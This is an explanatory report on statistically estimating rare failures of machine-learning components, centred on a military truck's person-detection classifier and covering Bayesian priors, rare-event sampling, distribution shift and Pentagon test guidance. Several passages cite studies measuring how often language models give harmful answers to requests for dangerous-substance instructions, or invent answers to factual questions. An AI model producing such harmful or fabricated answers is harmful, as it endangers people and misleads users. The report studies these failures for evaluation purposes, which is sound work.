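A long clean run has two possible explanations. The component may be good, or it may be bad and have been tested during an easy stretch, such as a month of clear weather on an empty road. In the extreme case, every demand in the test has the same result as the first. A component that fails once in 1,000 demands on average then has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length. A good component with independent results becomes less likely to pass as the test gets longer. If it fails once in 10,000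 demands on average, it has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 demands but only a 5% chance of passing 30,000.

In a simple example, an assessor is 90% sure that the component is good, meaning that it fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and its results are independent. The assessor gives a 9% chance that it fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, also independently, and a 1% chance that it has the same failure rate but either passes every demand or fails every demand.

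| Clean demands | Probability that the component is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 98% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

The first 5,000 successful demands nearly rule out the possibility that the component is bad and its results are independent. Further successes are mainly evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Salako and Zhao had found the same rise and fall in 2022 with a simpler model, and proved that worst-case confidence always falls to zero eventually if the assessor allows any chance that successes cluster. Allowing for the possibility that failures and successes tend to alternate had no noticeable effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with some. This makes sense because a few failures show that the tests were hard enough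 to cause them and that the scoring could detect them.

The decline in the example is steep because the assessor rules out failure rates below 1 in 10,000, so it is not a reason for programs to stop testing early. Someone who also allowed for a rate of 1 in a million would find 30,000 clean demands much less surprising. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for a chance that the software has no faults brings the independent and cautious answers much closer together. An assessor would find that belief hard to defend for an image classifier, but might be able to defend allowing for a lower failure rate.

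A team that records surprisingly few failures should check whether the encounters were too easy, whether they came from enough separate days and sites, and whether the scoring missed failures.

### What could justify θ for a trained network?

All of these calculations start from θ, and it is unclear how to choose it for a trained network. For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified to a similar standard, that later proved free of safety faults. Even there the data are poor. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They also pointed out that good development practice is evidence that software may have no faults, but is little help in judging whether a faulty program fails once in 1,000 demands or once in a million. A trained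 network almost certainly makes some errors, so evidence of good development practice does not help much.

Salako and Muhammad list other possible sources, including independent tests, robustness analyses, experience with comparable classifiers and structured interviews with experts. American nuclear safety studies have used such interviews where measurements were lacking. Independent tests are the most convincing source, but an assessor who uses them to set θ cannot count them again among the n clean demands. Experience with comparable classifiers may even weaken the case for a very low failure probability. The paper cites a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors. This result supports a floor on the failure probability but gives little reason to believe that a new detector fails less than once in 10 billion decisions.

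Small disagreements about θ also greatly change how much testing is needed. In the truck example, an assessor who sets θ at 80% needs 1,730 clean encounters, while one who sets it at 94% needs only about 210. No expert can reliably distinguish those two levels of confidence for a neural network. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation over the range of defensible values. If that range is 80% to 94%, the program should plan for 1,730 clean encounters.

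Zhao and colleagues reply that θ can come from a separate safety channel instead of the network. This channel is a simple system without machine learning that detects danger and stops the vehicle. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and their confidence in it then becomes confidence in the whole vehicle. Similarly, at Sizewell B, a hardwired secondary system with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands backed up the protection software.

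*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to calculate the benefit with simple arithmetic. If the assessor is 90% confident that the simple channel is perfect, meaning that it never fails to act because of a design fault, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(network fails) × P(channel is imperfect)

For a classifier that misses 1 person in 1,000, the result is at most 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The formula pessimistically assumes that an imperfect channel fails whenever the network does, so nobody has to argue that the two fail independently. It leaves out hardware faults, which need their own estimate.

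The argument is sound for the truck, but it does not give a θ for the classifier, whose failure rate still has to be estimated by testing. The argument also requires a channel simple enough to be perfect. Strigini (2021), who co-wrote the 2020 paper, cautions that perfection is less likely in more complex surroundings, partly because designers must trade missed dangers against false alarms. He adds that the channel's benefit depends on which dangerous situations the main system creates, so retraining the network can change that benefit. Popov is more pessimistic, and describes both the perception systems and the safety monitors of autonomous vehicles as having only modest reliability. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

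The strength of the reply therefore depends on where the truck drives. In a fenced depot at walking pace, a laser scanner could stop the truck for any solid object within 10 metres. Needless stops would do little harm, and engineers could examine the whole rule. A θ of 90% for the truck might be defensible there. On a forest track at 50 kilometres per hour, the same rule would stop the truck for every overhanging branch. A rule that told branches from people would need something like the classifier it was meant to check.

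Writing θ down is useful even when the evidence for it is weak. Strigini (2025) observes that stating a probabilistic argument formally can expose an outlandish claim, and that a similar but more modest claim, supported by evidence, may be defensible. A program that cannot justify a θ above one half for its classifier should plan for at least the classical 3/p tests and use the safety channel to support a separate claim about the truck.

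## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Measuring a very low failure rate takes far more tests than bounding it with a zero-failure test, because the testers have to see enough failures for luck to average out. If the failure probability is p and the testers run N independent tests, the typical relative error of the measured rate is

√((1 − p) / (N · p))

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in a million with an error of 10% takes about 100 million tests, of which about 100 would fail. Four methods can reduce the number of tests, but each relies on an assumption about how the component fails.

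### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing on inputs chosen to fail more often, then weighting each result to recover the failure probability in use. The testers draw inputs from a distribution q of their own choice instead of the operational profile w, and estimate

p ≈ (1/N) · Σ [w(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The sum runs over the N tested inputs, and f(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The ratio w(x)/q(x) is the weight. If an input is 500 times as common in testing as in use, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

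Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the truck's encounters happens in fog, where the classifier misses 1 person in 100, and that it never misses anyone in clear weather. Then p is 1 in 100,000, and plain sampling would need 10 million encounters for an error of 10%. If the testers instead run 20,000 encounters, half of them in fog, they can expect about 100 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, which is 1 in 100,000. The error is still about 10%, with 500 times fewer tests.

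Calculating the weights requires knowing how often the system will encounter fog in use. If fog is twice as common as assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and running more tests does not correct the error.

Real savings tend to be smaller. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of highway in California. The driving system under test controlled one vehicle, and models trained on traffic videos controlled the others. A run counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold. To find a good q, they ran a batch of simulations, selected the most dangerous 1% or so, made similar runs more likely and repeated the process. Under the resulting distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the test vehicle, and there were 2 to 20 times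 as many dangerous runs as under plain sampling.

Searching for q also takes simulations. For a driving system that relied mainly on laser scanning, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, and the estimate took another 100,000. Plain sampling with the same 600,000 simulations would have given a more precise answer. For a camera-based system, the search took only 20,000 simulations, and importance sampling saved effort.

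### When the tests miss a failure region

The fog example assumed that the classifier never misses anyone in clear weather. Suppose instead that 1 in 10,000 clear-weather encounters involves someone crouching behind a crate, and that the classifier misses half of these people. The true failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000. The 10,000 clear-weather tests would include about one crouching person, and would have a 61% chance of recording no misses. The testers would then report 1 in 100,000 with an apparent error of 10%, although the true rate is about six times as high. If they recorded one clear-weather miss, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 11 in 100,000, nearly twice the true rate.

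These errors cancel out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But a program usually runs the test once, and the most likely estimate is far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

Testing only in fog would be worse, because no number of tests would reveal the crouching people. A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the operational profile. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. This limits how much a single surprising failure can distort the estimate, but unknown failures in clear weather turn up no faster than under plain sampling. The testers should therefore also report the clear-weather results separately. By the rule of three, 10,000 encounters without a miss give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the estimate.

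O'Kelly's results may show some under-coverage. Importance sampling gave a lower rate than plain sampling in seven of eight comparisons, including one where the rates were 1.9 and 4.3 in 10,000, respectively. But the comparisons overlap and the plain estimates are noisy, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

Small language models allow a cleaner check, because researchers can run them billions of times. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, and selected tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the network's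 internal activations.

However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which real testers would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so its estimate was zero. The best of the older extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rates, which is usually the better error for a safety claim.

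Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often larger models give harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000. The rates were also very sensitive to wording. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was 5 in a trillion, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000.

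The weights are easy to compute for a language model because it provides the exact probability of each answer. Nobody can compute the probability that a truck's camera will record a particular photograph, so testers have to define the classifier's weights by conditions they can count, such as weather, distance and clothing.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Testers may not know which conditions cause failures, but they may be able to score how close each encounter came to one. For the truck, a suitable score is the margin, the distance between the point where the classifier first reports a person and the last point at which the truck can still stop. A margin below zero is a failure. Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, uses such a score to break one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

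P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level)

Each level is a smaller margin than the one before. Six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a failure probability of 1 in a million. In a simulator, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among these sets the first level.
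2. Copy the 100 encounters until there are 1,000, and change each copy slightly, for example by moving the person or dimming the light. Reject any change that takes the margin back above the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the remaining encounters in the proportions in which they occur in use.
3. Keep the 100 smallest margins again and repeat until the level reaches zero. Then multiply the probabilities of all the steps.

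If the altered copies were independent, reaching an error of 10% would take about 5,400 simulations per level, or 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice, the copies resemble the encounters they came from, so the saving is smaller.

The method assumes that failures develop gradually along the chosen score. Suppose the classifier detects most people with 30 metres to spare but never detects anyone under an umbrella. No encounter with an umbrella has a small remaining margin, so the early levels contain no intermediate cases that lead towards these failures. The copies would move towards fog and darkness, and the estimate would leave out the umbrella failures. *SCARCE* (2026), which tries to learn a suitable score from data, points out that designing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of how failures arise. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to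 Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests, already use similar techniques and see the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method depends on the score used to group partial outputs. In one experiment, a small model wrote children's stories, and for one opening about 1.2 in 100,000 were toxic. The researchers paused generation at intervals, grouped the partial stories by score, and made extra copies of those in rare groups. Each run used 14,336 samples.

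| Score used to group unfinished stories | Efficiency relative to plain sampling | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations early on, then toxicity so far | 2.16 times | 2.9% |
| Toxicity so far | 0.38 times | 5.9% |
| Random | 0.18 times | 91.2% |

Grouping by toxicity did worse than plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its start. Even with the best score in the table, the estimates varied from run to run by more than the failure rate itself.

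### Choosing which inputs to label

A classifier can process stored images quickly, so a program may care more about saving labels than runs. In stratified testing, the testers divide the footage into groups, label a random sample from each, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of the operational profile. The most efficient division of labels, known as Neyman allocation, gives group h a number of labels proportional to

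W_h · √(p_h · (1 − p_h))

where W_h is the group's share of use and p_h is its failure rate.

The truck in the earlier example does 90% of its driving in daylight, 9% at dusk and 1% on rainy nights, with failure rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 respectively. Its overall failure rate is about 7 in 10,000. The table shows how many labelled encounters it takes to measure that rate to within 10%.

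| Approach | Daylight | Dusk | Rainy nights | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 90% | 9% | 1% | 147,000 |
| Neyman allocation | 64% | 20% | 16% | 42,500 |
| Mostly rainy nights | 5% | 5% | 90% | 386,000 |

Most of the failures happen on rainy nights, but labelling almost only rainy-night encounters gives a worse estimate than labelling a random sample, because daylight encounters are so common that even a small uncertainty about their failure rate has a large effect on the total. Testers using Neyman allocation need rough failure rates in advance, usually from a pilot sample.

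Active testing chooses individual images to label. A second model, or the classifier's own confidence, indicates which answers are likely to be wrong, and the testers select those images more often and weight the results accordingly. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate results, but describes the computation needed to choose what to label as a significant barrier for large models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares its method with random selection at a budget of 100 labels. A hundred labels are enough to study common errors, but not failures as rare as 1 in 1,000.

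Active testing also estimates the classifier's failure rate on the stored footage, not in use on the truck, so it cannot support a tighter bound on the failure rate in use than labelling all the footage would. If the second model misses the same people as the classifier, their images look safe and the testers rarely label them, which is another case of under-coverage.

### Extrapolating from near misses

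Extreme-value statistics uses the worst results in a sample to estimate how often even worse ones occur. Suppose that in 1,000 real encounters the truck's margin falls below 20 metres 100 times, below 15 metres 10 times and below 10 metres once. Each 5-metre reduction in margin makes the event ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the margin falls below 5 metres in 1 encounter in 10,000 and below zero in 1 in 100,000.

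Without the extrapolation, 1,000 encounters with no failure support a bound of only 3 in 1,000. The other factor of 300 comes from assuming that the pattern continues below the smallest margin in the test, where there is no data to check it. People under umbrellas would break the pattern, because the classifier fails to detect them without any near misses first.

Road-safety researchers use this approach because crashes are rare and near misses are common. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), they fit a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extend it to the point of collision, because they can't estimate how likely a crash is from the number of near misses alone. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews earlier studies of ordinary driving data, in which the predicted collision rate depended heavily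 on how researchers measured danger.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested such forecasts against much larger samples. They generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, and measured the probability q that a given request would produce a harmful answer. They converted q to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small sample:

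log(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

One study used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also tried a different curve, fitted to the whole sample instead of the ten highest scores. When they forecast how often a request would exceed a given probability, the straight line was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the other curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A tester without the larger sample could not have checked which was more accurate. The experiments also drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not test how well the forecasts would work if users changed their requests.

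### Finding failures without measuring their rate

A team that searches for failures and finds ten knows that the component can fail, but not how often. The ten failures might require combinations of light and posture that will never occur in the truck's lifetime, or they might involve something common, such as a person in a raincoat. Jones and colleagues add that a search can miss common failures if it covers the wrong inputs.

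Searches are still useful because they can find problems that random testing misses. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran two search methods on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. One looked for the most likely sequence of sensor errors that would lead to a collision, and the other generated a varied set of failures. Both found simulated collisions when vehicles merged or cut in, while plain random simulation found none. Engineers can use these cases to fix the software, but the number of collisions found depends on how hard the team searched.

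Wu and Hilton point out that testers can turn any search into a rate estimate if they can compute the weights, which requires knowing how likely the search was to select each input and how likely that input is in use. Sometimes a simpler calculation gives a lower bound. If the search shows that the classifier misses everyone under an umbrella, and umbrellas appear in one of every 5,000 encounters, the failure probability is at least 1 in 5,000. This doesn't give an upper bound, because the search may have missed other failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

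### Simulated and real failure rates

Importance sampling and splitting often need a simulator, because a test track cannot supply thousands of slightly altered encounters. They then estimate the failure rate in the simulator, which O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge is only meaningful if the model of the surrounding traffic is accurate. For a classifier, the simulated images must also be hard to classify for the same reasons as real ones. A simulator that draws every coat with crisp edges may never produce an image like one a real camera takes at dusk, in which a grey coat blurs into the background.

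Paired tests can measure part of the gap. Engineers drive a real encounter, reconstruct it in the simulator and compare the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs to correct the average from a larger set of simulations. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation r between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its value with the n real tests alone:

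1 − r² · k / (n + k)

The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.99 for a vehicle's closest distance to others at intersections. With 781 extra simulations, 138 pairs of real and simulated tests gave as precise an average as 807 real tests. The correlation was only 0.07 for a walking robot's ability to follow speed commands, and the simulations saved almost no real tests. Training a model to predict the robot's real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, which reduced the number of pairs needed from 200 to 145.

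These results concern averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. Pairs are much less informative about rare failures because

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure, simulated success)

Suppose the simulated failure rate is 1 in a million, and the team runs 3,000 random pairs without seeing a real failure that the simulator missed. By the rule of three, the last term could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The bound on the real failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, the same as the team would get from 3,000 real encounters without a failure and no simulator.

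Pairs are more useful when the component fails often. If the truck's classifier misses 1 person in 20 on rainy nights, 400 paired encounters would include about 20 real misses. The team could check whether the simulator reproduces those misses and whether it adds false ones. Good agreement would justify using the simulator to study other rainy-night encounters, such as ones at higher speed. It would not show that the simulator is accurate in daylight, where 400 pairs would probably contain no misses.

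## Whether test inputs match the inputs met in use

Real test footage can be as misleading as simulated footage if it comes from the wrong place, season or time of day. Suppose the truck's classifier misses 1 person in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night, and the testers collect 90% of their encounters by day. The measured failure rate will be close to

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 0.11%. If half of the truck's encounters in use happen at night, its failure rate there will be

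0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00505

or about 0.51%, nearly five times as high.

A larger test would not reveal the difference. After a million encounters with the same 90/10 split, the testers would have about 1,090 misses and could report a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.115%. That bound would be valid only for the distribution they sampled. Its 5% allowance for error covers only chance variation in the sample, not sampling from the wrong distribution. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the test distribution and the operational profile.

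### Conditions, base rates and correct answers

In the example, only the mix of conditions changes. Each photograph still has the same correct answer, and the classifier still gives the same output for it. The separate rates for day and night therefore still apply, as long as the night photographs in the test resemble those met in use.

A test set can match how often each condition occurs in use but not how often conditions occur together. Suppose the classifier misses 1 person in 20 on rainy nights and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. In use, half of the encounters happen at night and 10% in rain, and because it mostly rains after dark, 8% happen on rainy nights. The test set also has 50% night and 10% rain, but most of its rainy encounters happen by day, so only 1% of its encounters are on rainy nights. The measured miss rate would be about 6 in 10,000, while the rate in use would be about 41 in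 10,000.

The base rate of targets can also differ between testing and use. Suppose half of the test images contain a person, compared with 1 in 1,000 images in use, and the classifier misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty images. In testing, it fails on 0.55% of images, and 99.9% of its alarms are real. In use, it fails on only about 0.1% of images, but half of its alarms are false. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same in both settings, so testers should report those two rates and use them with the base rate in use to calculate the other figures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. On a test set in which half of the cases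 were attacks, the same model would be 50% accurate.

Sometimes the correct output for an image changes between testing and use. At the test site, a soldier standing on the verge may be outside the truck's path, so the classifier is right to ignore him. At a base with narrower roads, the truck has to stop for anyone on the verge, so the same output for the same photograph is a failure. A program that recognises hostile vehicles has this problem whenever both armies drive the same model of tank. Testers have to relabel the stored images under the new rule and score the component again, because adjusting how often each image occurs cannot correct the old failure rate.

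In the guidebook, the Department of Defense uses "drift" for the loss of performance caused by any change in environment or mission. A program still has to identify the kind of change, because reweighting the test results can correct for a different mix of inputs or a different base rate, but not for a change in the correct answer to a given input.

### How far the failure rate can move

If testers know roughly how the two distributions differ, they can bound the failure rate in use without knowing which inputs the component fails on. Let p_test be the failure rate under the test distribution and p_use the rate in use. If no input is more than M times as likely in use as in testing, then no failure can count for more than M times as much, so

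p_use ≤ M · p_test

In the first example, night encounters are five times as common in use as in testing, and day encounters are less common, so M is 5. The bound is 5 × 0.109%, or about 0.55%. This is close to the true failure probability of 0.51% because nearly all failures happen at night.

The same factor applies to a zero-failure test. If the classifier detects everyone in 2,995 encounters with the 90/10 split, the testers can claim a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the test distribution but only 5 in 1,000 for use. To claim 1 in 1,000 for use, they would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 2,995 if they had drawn the encounters from the mix met in use.

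M has to hold for every kind of input, including kinds that differ in ways nobody recorded. Suppose that 98% of the people in the night tests wore reflective belts, and that nobody wears one in the field. Night encounters with people not wearing belts then make up 0.2% of encounters in testing and 50% in use. M is therefore 50% / 0.2% = 250, and the bound on the failure rate in use rises to 27%.

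Another bound uses the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ · Σ |w_use(x) − w_test(x)|

Here w_use(x) and w_test(x) are the probabilities of input x in use and in testing. The distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the component fails are such a set, so p_use and p_test cannot differ by more than TV. For the 90/10 test and the half-and-half use, TV is 0.4, so the bound shows only that the failure rate in use is below about 40%. The bound is weak because it allows for a component that fails on all the extra night encounters.

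The total variation bound is even less helpful for claims of very rare failure. Even if a component never fails on the test distribution, the bound supports a claim of one failure in a million in use only if the distance between the two distributions is at most one in a million. If rainy nights made up 1% of the tests and 1.01% of use, the distance would be at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too large. The ratio bound is much less sensitive to this small mismatch. If every other difference is as slight, M is about 1.01, so the failure rate in use can be at most about 1.01 times the rate in testing.

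Checking that test inputs match the inputs met in use to within one in a million would take a lot of data. Suppose some kind of input is missing from the test set. By the rule of three, showing that it occurs in fewer than one in a million demands takes about 3 million demands from use, none of them of that kind. A direct test showing that the component fails on fewer than one in a million demands would need just as many, with no failures, but the testers would also have to judge the component's answers.

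### Conditions that nobody tested

The ratio bound breaks down completely for inputs that occur in use and never in testing, because no finite M covers them. The testers can set these inputs aside and assume that the component fails on all of them. If they make up a share u of the demands in use, and M covers everything else, then

p_use ≤ M · p_test + u

Suppose 1% of the truck's encounters happen in snow and the test included none of these. Sampling alone then cannot show that the failure rate is below 1%, even after a billion dry-weather encounters without a failure, because a classifier that misses everyone in snow could produce the same results.

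A component can fail on most unfamiliar inputs, as one US Air Force test showed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy on these data at "maybe about 25 percent". If 1% of a system's demands came from conditions like these, they would add about 0.75 percentage points to its failure rate, compared with 1 point if the system failed on all of them.

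The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers on the unfamiliar data, so a low-confidence alarm would have given the operators little warning. Simpson's remarks include no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so they do not show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%, as readers could easily conclude from the headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021) repeated. The story is an official's recollection and gives no sample size. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it also does not show which of them mattered. But it is a plausible account of a common military problem. As Defense One points out, pictures of pedestrians from every angle are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

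Newer models are also sensitive to their inputs. Phi-4's rate of harmful answers, for example, jumped after a harmless-looking rewording. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. Those ranges reflect differences between models as well as between questions, so they are weaker evidence of this sensitivity than the Phi-4 result, where the model stayed the same.

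A small number of tests in the missing condition can greatly lower the bound. If the classifier detects everyone in 299 snowy encounters, its failure rate in snow is at most 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. Snow then adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate, instead of 1 in 100. Another thousand encounters in dry weather would lower the truck's overall bound much less. Two 95% bounds hold together with only 90% confidence, so to keep 95% for their sum, the testers could use 97.5% for each, which takes about 370 snowy encounters.

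The program could instead keep the truck in the depot when it snows, which removes those demands from the operational profile. This works well for conditions a dispatcher can recognise in time, but it doesn't help with conditions nobody has thought of, such as the umbrellas that always prevent the classifier from detecting what is behind them. The program can look for such conditions by recording unlabelled footage on the truck's planned routes and checking it for scenes unlike any in the test set.

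### Reweighting the results

When an existing test set contains every condition but in the wrong proportions, testers can correct the measured failure rate with the same weights as in importance sampling and stratified testing, where they choose the proportions in advance.

Suppose the testers ran 100,000 encounters with the 90/10 split and recorded 9 misses by day and 100 at night. The miss rates are 1 in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night, and weighting them equally gives the correct 0.51%. However, the 10,000 night encounters now carry half the weight. The corrected rate therefore has a typical error of about 10%, the same as the testers would get from only roughly 20,000 encounters drawn from the right mix.

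The correction also depends on the estimated shares, which more testing does not improve. If nights make up 60% of encounters instead of 50%, the failure rate in use is 0.60%. The program can easily measure such shares for a vehicle already in service, using clocks and weather records without labeling any images. Before a vehicle enters service, the shares are forecasts, and for wartime they depend on guesses about where and how the war will be fought.

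An assessor who distrusts the forecast can use the failure rate in the worst condition. It is an upper limit for any mix of the tested conditions, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. Here the limit is 1%, about twice the rate in use, and it would still hold if the truck drove only at night. Later users can make either calculation only if the testers report results by condition, not just the overall 0.11%.

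Reweighting by day and night still assumes that the test nights resemble the nights in use, and the reflective belts would make that assumption false. The testers could divide the night encounters further by clothing, moonlight and distance, but each division leaves fewer encounters in each group, and they cannot calculate a failure rate to weight for a group that has none.

### Splitting the inputs into cells

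Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, took this division as far as it will go. The team, which included two researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, divided the whole space of possible inputs into small cells. The overall failure rate is then

p = Σ Op_i · λ_i

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λ_i is the failure rate in that cell.

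The researchers demonstrated the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points on a square with sides of length 1. They measured how close points with different correct labels are to each other, then divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, which is small enough that each should contain only one correct label. To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, they smoothed the available data points into a continuous density. To estimate each cell's failure rate, they ran the classifier on random points from the cell and counted the answers that differed from its correct label. If a cell contained data with conflicting labels, they assumed that the classifier always fails there.

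Their upper bound improves on simple reweighting, which treats the operational profile as exact, because it includes the uncertainty about both the profile and the failure rates. But the calculation assumes that all these estimates are independent, which is doubtful. The smoothing in the Siemens example spread each data point over about 50 cells in distance, so a gap in the data lowers the estimates for thousands of neighbouring cells at once. If the classifier's failures are concentrated in that area, the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

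Empty cells are a more serious weakness. When a cell has no data point to show the correct label, the method samples random points from the cell and treats the classifier's most common answer as correct. Zhao and colleagues justify this by assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. That assumption fails in the places that matter most for safety. If the classifier misses everyone under an umbrella, and the data contain no umbrellas, the method would treat "no person" as the correct answer in those cells and estimate a failure rate near zero.

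With only two coordinates, the testers can fill most of the cells that matter. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, much smaller than one from a truck's camera, has 784 coordinates. Dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would create about 10^236 cells, practically all of them empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly and that labelled data are scarce, and they call their solutions to both problems preliminary. Dong and colleagues later extended the method with more attention to scale, and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

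A truck program could define its cells by conditions that people can count. Four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five distances, five types of clothing and three postures make 1,200 cells. Supporting a bound of 1 in 100 in every cell would take 299 encounters without a failure in each, or about 359,000 in total, and more to make all 1,200 bounds hold at the same time. If the testers could draw encounters at random from the operational profile, they would need only 299 to support the same bound for the overall rate. The extra tests let the testers change the weights later, so it makes sense to run them for the few conditions whose shares are most uncertain.

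The cell method may be more useful as a source of prior beliefs than as a final estimate. Zhao and colleagues present it partly as a follow-up to the 2020 work on conservative Bayesian inference, which required an initial confidence in the component but did not show how to obtain it. An assessor would have to discount any confidence that came from empty cells.

### What Pentagon guidance asks for

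The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, in which military test organisations check a system under realistic conditions. It requires a plan that covers four sets of data. Developers use the training set to fit the model and the validation set to tune it, and they share a test set with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, has no examples in common with the other three, and the testers withhold it from the developers.

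Withholding the test data protects against its reuse but does not make it resemble the mission. The manual therefore also requires the independent test set to be operationally representative and to use existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defense planning. Planning scenarios are a sensible starting point because they at least specify where the system would be used and against whom. But they are forecasts, and a test set that matches one scenario may match the actual war poorly.

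The Department of Defense manual also requires test organisations to define what makes their testing adequate, and suggests as one measure how closely the test data represent the actual operational environment. It sets no threshold for closeness, and a single threshold would make little sense, because a mismatch of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters for a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100 but can invalidate a claim of 1 in a million.

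The February 2025 guidebook advises government test teams on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. It recommends more precise checks on the data, including whether they cover the whole mission and whether they are "statistically representative with respect to relevant labels or events". It also recommends that the data match the mission in how often situations occur and how often they occur together. A team that followed this advice would notice that the test set in the earlier example had too few rainy nights.

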